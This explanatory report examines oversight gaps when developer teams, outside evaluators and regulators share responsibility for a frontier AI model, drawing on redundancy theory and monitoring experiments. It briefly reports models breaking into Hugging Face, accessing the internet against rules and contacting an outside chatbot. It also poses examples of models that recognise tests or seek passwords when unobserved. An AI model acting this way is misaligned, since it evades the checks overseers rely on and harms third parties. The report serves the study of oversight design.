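# Oversight gaps when many bodies share responsibility for one frontier AI system

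## Who is responsible for a frontier AI model, and how shared responsibility can fail

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether released to the public or used only in-house. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones. Many people share the job of keeping such a model from doing harm. Inside the company, research, security and safety staff each handle part of it, and the board supervises them. Outside organisations test the model, and public agencies in several countries enforce whatever law applies. "Oversight" here means all of this work to find out what a model does and to step in when it does something dangerous.

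Older hazardous industries also divide the work, but under more settled rules. Gold wrote in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a 2026 report for CNN, that laboratories handling viruses or radioactive material work under established laws and protocols, while AI testing has no equivalent standards. As a result, many of the rules that determine who may stop an AI model are in documents that the companies wrote for themselves.

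OpenAI has published enough of these documents for a reader to follow a hypothetical model through them, from its first training run to an accident. Some of what they describe also applies to its rivals. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers and lists conditions for halting a deployment among the common elements.

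### Training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In the research stage, the model practises many tasks inside sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments that limit what it can access. Several groups work on this stage, and each sees things that the others may not. Researchers choose the tasks and run the training, and security engineers maintain the sandboxes. Alignment staff, who work to make the model behave as its developers intend, study how it goes about the tasks.

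Automated monitors also scan the model's actions and reasoning. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A *decision right* is the recognised power to order an action, such as stopping a test or withdrawing a model. Here three teams share one, which is a case of *overlap*, where two or more bodies hold authority over the same matter. If one team misses the alert, the other two can still act, but OpenAI did not name a person who must act first.

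OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but the decision takes longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes, so about an hour can pass before anyone has to stop the model. The process can be even slower in practice. A Japanese news account of the rules, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), includes a September case in which monitors detected within 15 minutes that a model was sending questions to an outside chatbot, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that.

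Whether to continue training is a separate decision, and the duty to justify it is weaker. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two danger levels. Models at the "High" level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and only those at the "Critical" level also need them during development. By September 2026, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It was still working on a framework to make that a rule.

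The *jurisdiction* of a government or other body is the range of matters over which it has the legal power or duty to act. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy Californian and European Union law. The framework applies the company's risk assessments to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. The laws themselves may reach further. If they do not, a model used only inside the company falls largely into a *gap*, meaning a matter over which no body has authority, or no body with authority acts. This is a practical worry because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal-only research model did most of the damage when, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

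### Use inside the company

Once the model passes a safety review, employees start using it for real work. It can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, as 日本時事新聞 reported. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk.

More people also see what the model does, which helps find failures. During limited internal use of one long-running model, OpenAI's staff observed failures that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Much safety knowledge therefore comes from ordinary users of the model, after specialists have finished their formal checks.

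Moving a model from research to internal use involves several *handoffs*, in which one person, team or body passes information or responsibility to another. What the researchers noticed in training has to reach whoever approves wider access, and later whoever answers the alarms. That information does not always reach them. In 2026, one OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but by OpenAI's own account, the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what was happening.

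### Outside evaluation and the decision to release

Before release, an *external evaluator* may examine the model. This is any public or private body outside the developer that tests a model or investigates its behaviour. One example is METR, a private organisation. Another is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department that tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement.

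OpenAI largely decides when to call on private evaluators. In its Preparedness Framework, the company promised to work with third parties to test a model's dangerous capabilities if it judges that a deployment warrants it, and "when available and feasible". The wording was firmer by November 2026, when OpenAI described outside testing as part of the process for releasing its most capable models. Neither text gives evaluators the power to delay a release. They report their findings to OpenAI, whose own staff weigh them.

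OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the test results and the safeguards. It is probably the best-informed body in the chain, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. Leadership can decide without the group taking part, and OpenAI says explicitly that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

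The chief executive answers to the board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Fortune (2025) described it as a four-person panel with the authority to halt releases. The campaign Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed model releases. The campaign considers this limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to do its job.

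The committee may not hear about every safety concern. When it became an independent committee in 2024, OpenAI said that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can also demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. A worried employee deep in the research organisation is at least two handoffs away from the people who can overrule the chief executive. In principle, any employee may raise a concern directly if it involves a breach of the framework, but someone has to recognise the problem as a breach first.

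### An accident after release

Suppose the model is now on the market, and a customer runs it as an agent that carries out tasks on its own. The agent breaks into the servers of a third company. That company may well notice first and can block the intruder from its own servers, but it may have no idea whose model is behind the attack, and it cannot switch the model off. The customer can shut down only its own integration, as the blogger Goryachev points out about firms that run agents on models they did not build. OpenAI can cut off the model everywhere, provided somebody tells it about the attack.

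An accident involving an OpenAI model could fall under two of the company's plans at once, one for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. Staff then work out whether any law requires them to report it. Two legal entities may be accountable. The Frontier Governance Framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice. The Irish company's own board oversees the risks for EU purposes, so two boards oversee the same model and neither manages it day to day. Authorities that rely on OpenAI for notice learn of the accident only after OpenAI has classified it as reportable.

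Some governments can also force a model off the market. Gold reported that in 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic pull two models. According to Goryachev, the European Commission's AI Office has been able since August 2026 to request that a company restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply to a whole market, and they are slower and less precise than a 35-second switch. An agency can also use them only on problems it has heard about.

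### Six ways for shared oversight to fail

The path above has quite different kinds of weak points. The list below groups them to organize the evidence on AI oversight. It is a working classification, not one established in law or in the research literature. The examples are invented.

1. **No body has the duty.** A company trains a model purely for its own research, and because every testing rule that applies to it begins at release, nobody has to test the model.
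2. **Each body leaves the matter to another.** A developer trims its tests for help with biological weapons because a government institute is testing the same model, while the institute concentrates on hacking because it assumes the developer has covered biology.
3. **Notice is late or goes to the wrong recipient.** A developer emails word of a break-in to an agency's press office, and the agency's security staff read it eleven days later.
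4. **Nobody combines the pieces of information.** One evaluator finds that a model can tell when it is in a test, another finds that it hunts for passwords when it thinks nobody is looking, and no one reads both reports.
5. **The body that knows cannot act.** Two days before a release an evaluator discovers that a key safeguard does not work, and its contract entitles it to tell the company and do nothing more.
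6. **Bodies give conflicting instructions.** A privacy regulator orders a company to delete the user data in its incident logs, and a safety regulator orders it to keep the logs whole.

The first two failures are the two forms of a gap, and they look identical from outside because in both cases nobody did the test. The rules show which kind of gap it is, and the two kinds need different remedies. A new legal duty fills the first kind, but applied to the second it may just add one more body that expects the others to do the work. Late notice and uncombined information, the third and fourth failures, are also easy to confuse. A single message sent promptly to the right body would have been enough to prevent the third, whereas in the fourth every message may have arrived on time without any of them being alarming by itself.

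Real cases tend to involve more than one of these failures. An evaluator's lack of power to stop a release (the fifth failure) does much less harm if its warning quickly reaches someone who has that power than if the warning is delayed. A bad outcome doesn't prove that shared oversight failed, since every body may have done its job and the model may have done something no test had looked for.

### What kinds of evidence there are

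Five kinds of evidence bear on these failures. Theories of organisation and regulation explain why a second overseer might help or hurt, but they depend on assumptions about what the overseers want and know. Experiments and statistical studies can test such assumptions, but usually with people and stakes very different from those in an AI laboratory. Legal texts establish which bodies may act, but are poor evidence of whether they did. Investigations of accidents in banking, aviation and other industries can reconstruct each handoff, but they concern technologies that change more slowly than AI and do not try to escape their test environments.

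The AI incident records of 2026 come closest to the subject, but they are few, and the companies involved wrote most of them. Disclosure is largely voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin (*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026) that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. OpenAI therefore set its own deadlines: six business days for a case that is ready to publish, twelve for one that needs a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases, which generally involve third parties. Cases with third parties show the most about how several bodies share responsibility, and they will be published last. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 had happened in October 2025.

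Disagreements over what to publish also stay inside the company. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group settles them, and Fried and Sabin reported that an employee overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. Outsiders mostly have to wait for information. Fortune (2026) reported that in late July OpenAI responded to public demands for details of the Hugging Face break-in by promising a technical report, but gave no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

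OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess how the models had behaved, and the two published their own report, which is a partial check on that account. But they assessed the models' alignment, which is a narrower question than who inside the company knew what, and when. The record as a whole is also biased in a way that no single investigation can correct, because a company that searches its logs for incidents and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The large number of cases from OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its oversight is worse than anyone else's.

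## Theories of overlapping authority: when a second overseer helps and when it harms

*Redundancy* means having several overseers do the same check, so that one can catch what another misses. Government reformers have often treated it as waste. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau defended it in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He opened with a flight that developed a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system".

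Landau argued against administrators who wanted no two agencies to do the same task. An organisation like that works only if all of its parts work. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post on defence procurement, quotes Landau's answer, which he took from the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that a highly reliable system can be made out of unreliable parts by adding enough spares. Landau added that the cost may be manageable, because each extra part multiplies the reliability of the whole.

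Suppose an overseer misses 20% of the dangerous faults in AI models. A second overseer, equally good and working independently, misses 20% of the faults the first let through, so 4% get past both. A third such overseer would cut that to 0.8%. Jonathan Bendor developed this argument further for government agencies in his 1985 book *Parallel Systems*.

The 4% figure holds only if the overseers' mistakes are unrelated, each overseer works as hard as it would alone, and any fault that either one catches gets fixed.

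That last assumption is doubtful when a warning has to pass through several people. As Acquisition Talk points out, a process with 100 steps that each work 99% of the time succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Warnings about AI models pass through fewer steps, but each step is probably much less reliable. If each of four handoffs succeeds 90% of the time, a warning arrives 66% of the time.

The reporting route can matter more than the number of overseers. Suppose one overseer catches 80% of faults and reports them through four handoffs, each of which passes on 90% of reports. The person who can act then hears about 52% of the faults. Adding a second overseer who reports through the same chain raises this to 63%, and giving the second overseer a separate chain raises it to 77%.

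### Faults that both overseers miss

A *common-cause failure* happens when several overseers fail together because they rely on the same source, method or assumption. If 10% of faults are invisible to both of two overseers, and each overseer misses 20% of faults overall, then each misses one in nine of the visible faults. Together they miss the 10% that neither can see and, by chance, about 1% more, for a total of about 11%. A third overseer of the same kind would reduce the total only to 10.1%.

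A second overseer who tends to miss the same faults as the first still helps, but a third is hardly worth adding. A less accurate overseer who uses a different method can be a better choice. If the first overseer misses 20% of faults and the second misses 40% for unrelated reasons, together they miss 8%.

Engineers have met this problem in airliners, the kind of machine that Landau admired. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses the DC-10, which had three hydraulic systems. Experts had considered it impossible to lose all three at once until it happened. *Redundancy Killers*, a 1998 engineering paper, describes two ways that supposedly separate parts can fail together. One failure can cause the other, or an outside event can cause both. Both could happen in AI testing. A developer's mistaken safety report might mislead the evaluator who relies on it, or a model that recognises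 tests might behave well for two evaluators who have never spoken to each other.

### Overseers who relax

*Free-riding* means that an overseer does less because it expects another to do the work. If two overseers each relax until they miss 50% of faults, together they miss 25%, which is worse than one careful overseer who misses 20%. Having two overseers is therefore still better if free-riding lowers each one's detection rate from 80% to anything above about 55%, but worse if the rate falls below that.

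Landau's calculation treats each overseer's effort as fixed. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, instead modelled a political "principal", such as a legislature, that decides how many agents should handle a task. The agents have their own policy preferences, which may oppose the principal's, and they choose their policies or how hard to work. Ting found that extra agents can help a principal whose agents have different aims from its own. They are less useful when one agent already shares the principal's aims, since that agent may leave the work to the others.

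A simpler example than Ting's model shows why. Suppose an agency catches 80% of faults if it checks carefully and 50% if it checks carelessly, and it cares only that a fault is caught, not who catches it. If it works alone, checking carefully raises detection by 30 percentage points. If a second agency is also checking carefully, the gain is only 6 points, because the pair's detection rate rises from 90% to 96%. If the second agency is careless, the gain is 15 points, from 75% to 90%.

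If the agency thinks the extra effort is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 20 points, it will be careful when it works alone but careless when a second agency also checks, whatever the second agency does. Two such agencies together catch 75% of faults, while either one alone would catch 80%. If a gain of 5 points is enough to justify careful work, both stay careful and catch 96%. Free-riding is a bigger worry for tests that take more effort. It is a smaller worry if each agency wants to be the one that finds the fault, which is one reason some scholars favour competition between agencies.

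Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied similar reasoning to security at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to add guards, and Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons. An added guard may be an insider who helps the attackers, which is a common-cause failure if one traitor can defeat the whole force. Guards may shirk because they count on one another. People who feel well protected may also take bigger risks, which Sagan called overcompensation. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a generic security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

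The harm from shirking depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, four stop 76%, and six stop none, because each guard's effectiveness has fallen to zero. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that guards probably do not behave like this, since many facilities around the world employ large forces. He instead assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. Five guards then stop about 92% of attacks, and the rate declines only slowly as more are added. If the loss is 5%, the rate rises to nearly 100% and stays there for any force of realistic size.

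Bunn also described ways that adding guards can improve each guard's work. Guards who expect to lose a fight may run away, so a stronger force may make them more willing to stay. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for any critical task, so that a single insider cannot cause a disaster. But he also added to Sagan's worries by noting that a facility that hires in a hurry may cut training and background checks. An AI evaluator that expands quickly could face the same problem.

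Bunn concluded that nobody knew the true curve and that theory alone could not determine it. He recommended using data from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already had to undergo. For AI, the equivalent would be to plant known faults in a model and compare how many one team finds with how many several teams find.

### Dangers that many agencies could regulate

In the models so far, somebody has already assigned the overseers their task. In *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003), the law professor William Buzbee considered what happens when nobody has. He compared regulators' attention to a shared resource, such as a pasture that many herders use and none has enough reason to look after. Biber, in *The More the Merrier*, summarizes Buzbee's claim as follows: overlapping jurisdiction may lead agencies to free-ride and regulate too little.

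The argument assumes that agencies respond to credit and blame, and that each can decline to act. An agency that regulates a new danger has to pay for the research and makes enemies in the industry. If its rule works, other agencies may share the credit. If no agency acts, the public has trouble deciding which one to blame.

Suppose dealing with a new danger earns credit worth 100 units and takes effort worth 30 units from the agency that does it. A single agency with clear jurisdiction receives all the credit, so it acts. If five agencies have some claim to the matter and expect to split the credit equally, each expects 20 units, which is less than the effort required, so none acts. Under Landau's assumptions, these five agencies would provide five chances to catch the danger.

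A new AI capability could easily end up in this position. A model that gives harmful medical advice might concern regulators of medical devices, consumer protection and professional licensing, and each could reasonably say that another is closer to the problem. Under Buzbee's assumptions, adding a sixth agency with the same vague authority would make matters worse. Giving one of the five a duty to act would help, provided that somebody notices when that agency fails to act.

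### Why legislatures divide authority, and why merging agencies does not reunite it

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give several explanations for why the US Congress so often gives related powers to more than one agency. Some involve self-interest. Committees fight for a share of any new authority for the agencies they oversee. Members can then claim credit for popular decisions and blame other members' agencies for unpopular ones.

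Overlap can also be a compromise. Freeman and Rossi describe an example in which the House, the Senate and the president disagree about car emissions. They could give authority to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which in the example cares mostly about pollution, or to the highway safety regulator, which is more concerned about the effect on established carmakers. Neither agency alone would write a rule that all three prefer to doing nothing. If both agencies have authority, they may settle on a rule in between that all three can accept.

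Congress may also have better reasons for creating overlap. It may want the expertise of several agencies, or hope that an industry will find it harder to capture two regulators than one. Sometimes nobody plans the overlap, and it arises because successive Congresses add powers to existing ones or courts reinterpret old laws. In 2007, for example, the Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases, which created a potential overlap between the EPA's authority over vehicle emissions and the highway regulator's authority over fuel economy.

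These origins affect what reformers can do later. Members of Congress who benefit from divided authority will resist attempts to simplify it, but they may welcome help fixing an overlap that arose by accident.

Freeman and Rossi dislike the word "redundancy" for most of these arrangements because it suggests that agencies are doing the same thing. Sometimes they are, as when the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law. More often they have related tasks, as when the Department of Agriculture regulates meat and poultry and the Food and Drug Administration regulates most other food. Agencies with different missions may also have to cooperate, as wildlife officials and border guards do on federal land. A project such as a power line may need the consent of several agencies, any of which can block it. Blanken and Lepore make a similar complaint about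 military planning in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, where they separate "true redundancy" from arrangements such as "mission overlap".

Landau's arithmetic applies only when the overseers check the same thing. A meat inspector won't catch contaminated lettuce that a produce inspector misses. Likewise, if one evaluator tests an AI model for help with biological weapons and another tests it for hacking, only one overseer has checked for each danger, so counting two overestimates the protection.

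Freeman and Rossi accept that merging the agencies is sometimes a sensible remedy. But Congress rarely manages it, and the president cannot carry out a large reorganisation alone. In the reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis, Congress kept the securities and commodity futures regulators separate, despite proposals to merge them.

Even when agencies merge, their overlap may remain. After September 11, Congress combined functions from more than forty agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. Disputes over jurisdiction continued, including in drug enforcement, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the arrangements could endanger officers. Freeman and Rossi argue that a merger can turn a problem between agencies into a problem within one. This is consistent with what happened at OpenAI in 2026, when warnings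 were lost between teams within the company.

They therefore favour better coordination, through tools such as consultation duties and written agreements. But their evidence against mergers is weaker than their argument. They call the benefits of the Homeland Security merger "highly debatable", which falls short of showing that it failed.

Biber, in his response, agreed that legal scholars should study agencies in combination, but he doubted that anyone could say in general whether overlap is good, because that depends on whether the agencies share a goal, on the policy area, on political pressure and on the agencies' internal cultures. In Freeman and Rossi's leading case, the EPA and the highway regulator worked together on a joint rule. Elsewhere, one agency may lobby another or hold a veto over it. An agency of engineers may react to a new responsibility differently from an agency of lawyers.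 Biber wanted research on when agencies cooperate willingly and when somebody has to make them, because forcing them takes time and political effort.

### Three separate choices

Camacho and Glicksman (2021) argue in *Designing Regulation Across Organizations* that reformers often choose the wrong remedy because they confuse three features of a regulatory system. Authority can be more or less centralised. It can overlap, or it can be distinct, with only one regulator for each matter. And regulators can coordinate or act independently. Each choice has its own advantages and drawbacks.

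| Choice | Advantages of one end | Advantages of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised or decentralised | Centralised: economies of scale, uniform rules | Decentralised: local knowledge, room to experiment |
| Overlapping or distinct | Overlapping: a safety net if one regulator fails or an industry captures it | Distinct: lower costs, clearer accountability |
| Coordinated or independent | Coordinated: pooled expertise, consistent rules, a check on free-riding | Independent: competition, less groupthink, less risk that nobody acts |

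Regulatory authority can be more or less centralised, overlapping and coordinated, in any combination. *How to Improve Allocations of Regulatory Authority*, an essay by Camacho and Glicksman for the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank, uses California's car emission rules as an example. Federal law generally displaces state law on car emissions (known as *preemption*), but California can ask the EPA for permission to set stricter standards. This makes authority fairly decentralised, because a state can write rules, overlapping, because the EPA writes them too, and coordinated, because California needs the EPA's approval. Federal officials under President Trump ended the permission, which made authority more centralised and less overlapping. Camacho and Glicksman complain that the officials considered only the savings to carmakers and not the loss of state rules as a safety net.

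Camacho and Glicksman's most telling example of a mismatched remedy is the reform of American intelligence after September 11. The official commission on the attacks found that agencies had communicated poorly and withheld cooperation, which are failures of coordination. Congress responded mainly by centralising authority under a new Director of National Intelligence. They argue that this did not fix the poor communication and gave up some of the variety that helps analysts interpret intelligence.

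Before the 2008 crash, some banks arranged their charters or transactions to fall under a lenient regulator. Many experts blamed overlapping authority, but Camacho and Glicksman argue that overlap would have prevented this, because a bank gains nothing by choosing a lenient regulator if a strict one also has authority over it. The same reasoning applies to AI developers that select their own evaluators. A developer can avoid a demanding evaluator if it needs only one, but not if several, including the demanding one, have a right to test the model.

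Camacho and Glicksman also recommend making these choices separately for each regulatory task. In food safety, they would centralise data collection so that the records are compatible, but let several agencies analyse the records because different analysts may draw different lessons. For AI incidents, this would mean that several bodies analyse one shared set of records and are free to reach different conclusions.

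### Who can stop a release

An overseer can miss a danger, but it can also stop a model that is safe. The political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann extended Landau's theory to include both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA could launch an unsafe shuttle or hold back a safe one. Requiring more approvals for a launch makes unsafe launches less likely, but it also makes NASA more likely to hold back a safe shuttle.

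The same trade-off applies to AI models. Suppose two independent overseers each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 10% of safe ones.

| Who can stop a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer, working alone | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two overseers | 4% | 19% |
| Two overseers, only if both agree | 36% | 1% |

Landau's 4% holds only if either overseer can stop the release alone. If both must agree to stop it, missed dangers are nearly twice as common as with one overseer. On both measures, a single overseer's rate is exactly halfway between the rates under the two rules.

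Which rule is better depends on how harmful each error is and how common dangerous models are. Suppose five out of 100 models are dangerous. Letting either overseer stop a release, instead of requiring both to agree, prevents 1.6 dangerous releases on average and causes about 17 more needless stops. Letting either one stop a release is therefore better if a dangerous release is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless stop. The ratio is surely far higher for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not for one that sometimes gives poor restaurant advice.

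The more cautious rule has a political weakness. In this example, about four in five of the models it stops are safe, so developers could cite many cases when they ask for a weaker rule.

Requiring every agency to agree can thus have opposite effects, depending on what needs their consent. Any one agency can block a power line if all must consent to it, but any one can also block a regulation if all must consent to that, which is why Camacho and Glicksman associate unanimity among regulators with inaction. Biber notes that the choice of rule also changes what an interest group must do to get its way. A company that wants to keep its model on the market needs to win over only one overseer if both must agree to withdraw it, but must win over both if either can withdraw it alone.

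Outside evaluators such as METR do not fit neatly into any row of the table, because they can warn a developer but cannot stop a release. Their value depends on how often the person who decides on the release acts on their warnings. If that person acts on half of an evaluator's correct warnings, the evaluator in effect misses 60% of dangerous models instead of 20%. If the developer's own team also misses 20% but can stop a release itself, the two together would let through 12%.

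## Experiments and statistical studies of shared oversight

The protection a second overseer adds depends on how much less carefully people check when they know somebody else is checking too. Psychologists have measured this in the laboratory. Free-riding on a fellow overseer is a form of *social loafing*, which means putting less effort into a task as part of a team than alone.

### Two people watching the same machine

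In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) put 36 people, nearly all students, in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Each person had three simultaneous tasks, one of which was to monitor an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers and announced what it would do about each. Fully checking a diagnosis required opening two readings. The researchers gave some people sole responsibility for this task. The others each met a partner who would monitor the same system from the next workstation, and they were told that only the pair's joint result would count.

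The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes. People working alone fully checked 112 of them on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The gap grew during the session because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with a partner checked slightly less. In pairs, at least one partner checked 125 diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone checked (p = 0.18).

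In the experiment by Cymek and colleagues, loafing removed about half of the possible benefit of adding a second person. Solo workers checked 78% of the diagnoses, while pairs together checked 87%. Two people who each kept up the solo rate and skipped diagnoses independently would have covered 95%. Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, but an experiment with 36 people can easily miss an improvement of 11%, which was the pairs' relative gain over solo workers.

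The automated system in that experiment never failed, so the researchers could measure how often people checked it but not how many failures they caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments in which the system did fail. People who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected to be evaluated only as a team, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when both partners' results were combined, the pairs did no better than one person working alone.

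Loafing alone would not usually produce a result this bad. If two people each lose a quarter of their detections but miss failures independently, together they still find more than a solo worker, unless the solo worker finds more than about 89% of failures. So either the solo workers were very good or partners tended to miss the same failures, though chance may also have played a part.

A further group in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* also shared the task but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as solo workers, and their pairs found more failures than one person. Expecting feedback was enough to produce this effect before any arrived, which suggests that an organisation may be able to prevent much loafing without changing who is responsible for what.

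### Checking after another person

Overseers of an AI model often work one after another, and an external evaluator may see the developer's test results before running its own tests. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, studied sequential checking with a task modelled on breast cancer screening. People searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the letter F. They moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, which let the computer record how much they searched and for how long. Only 10% of the images contained a target.

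The first experiment, with 60 people in the final sample, was "blinded", meaning that the two inspectors in a pair knew they would both inspect the same images but did not see each other's results. Cymek expected both inspectors to loaf, but they searched as much of each image as solo inspectors did and took about as long. Solo inspectors found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo inspectors. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over the whole session compared with 1.6 for solo inspectors.

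In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that Cymek had scripted and presented as the first inspector's. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the images and then stopped, so the supposed partner appeared to miss nine targets.

| | Seconds per image | Targets found, of the last nine | False alarms in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
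| First inspector | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Pair combined | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Much of the difference may therefore come from extra effort by the first inspectors, who knew somebody would see their work. Second inspectors also raised very few false alarms. They seem to have become more reluctant to mark anything their apparently excellent partner had left unmarked.

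The pairs did well again, but Cymek created them by combining the results of people who had worked in the first position with those of people who had seen the scripted marks. The real first inspectors found only about 45% of the targets, so anyone who had followed one of them would have seen many mistakes and might have worked harder.

Other experiments that Cymek reviews suggest that how well people check a colleague's work depends heavily on how reliable that colleague seems. People proofreading a document spent less time on it and missed more errors after a very reliable colleague had checked it, but not after a less reliable one had. In a simulated search for flaws in copper parts, the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws, and telling people that this inspector was highly experienced did not make them search less successfully.

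The clearest loafing among people checking one after another came from an earlier pair of experiments by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey on checking the quality of chemicals. Second checkers who saw the ratings of a nearly perfect partner cut their effort substantially, while those who could not see a partner's ratings did not. Unlike the people searching for letters, these checkers had other tasks to do at the same time. Other work may make it more tempting to leave a check to someone else, though the experiments differed in other ways too. Even so, teams found more defects than individuals in both chemical experiments.

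Results from real breast screening are less consistent. Some of the studies that Cymek cites found that a second reader detected slightly more cancers, another found no difference, and another found that false alarms outweighed the gain. In one Dutch comparison, hiding the first reader's opinion from the second marginally improved detection but also slightly increased false alarms. None of these screening studies measured effort, so they can't show whether disappointing results came from loafing or from tumours that both readers found hard to see.

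### Checking after a robot

AI companies increasingly use automated monitors to decide what people should look at. The closest experiment to this is Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), *Lean back or lean in?*, in which 42 students searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and bad soldering. The task took about 90 minutes. Some students worked alone, while the others received boards on which a robotic arm appeared to have already marked the defects. The robot's inspection was simulated, with 91 of the 96 defects marked correctly. The five it missed were all in the last quarter of the task.

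Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and students working after the robot found 3.3. The average number missed more than doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.7. Yet both groups searched nearly all of each board, took about the same time, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. The researchers suggest that the students who followed the robot looked at the defects without really seeing them, as pilots sometimes do with cockpit displays.

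The evidence for this is weak. It rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 is consistent with a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, which most researchers would not call significant. The students also weren't trained as inspectors and had little reason to care about the boards.

The robot did not make inspection worse overall. Students working alone found about 80% of all defects, while the other students and the robot together caught about 98%, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. Inattention did harm only among the defects the robot missed, which were the only ones that needed the second check. An AI company that measures the combined performance of its staff and automated monitor could easily overlook this problem, because the monitor's successes would hide how few of its failures the staff were catching.

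### Structured handoffs in hospitals

When an overseer catches a fault, the information still has to reach someone who can fix it. Hospitals have studied this problem extensively because responsibility for a patient passes from one doctor to another at every shift change. The best-known programme, I-PASS, is named for the five things a handoff should cover: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis step, the doctor taking over repeats back the main points and can ask questions.

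*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of I-PASS, a handoff programme introduced for trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The study compared six months before the programme with six months after it, at the same time of year, across 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
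|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that better care could have prevented | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that it could not have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, while handoffs took about as long as before. The small change in unpreventable harm was not statistically significant, which is reassuring because that figure would probably have fallen too if staff had become less likely to record problems.

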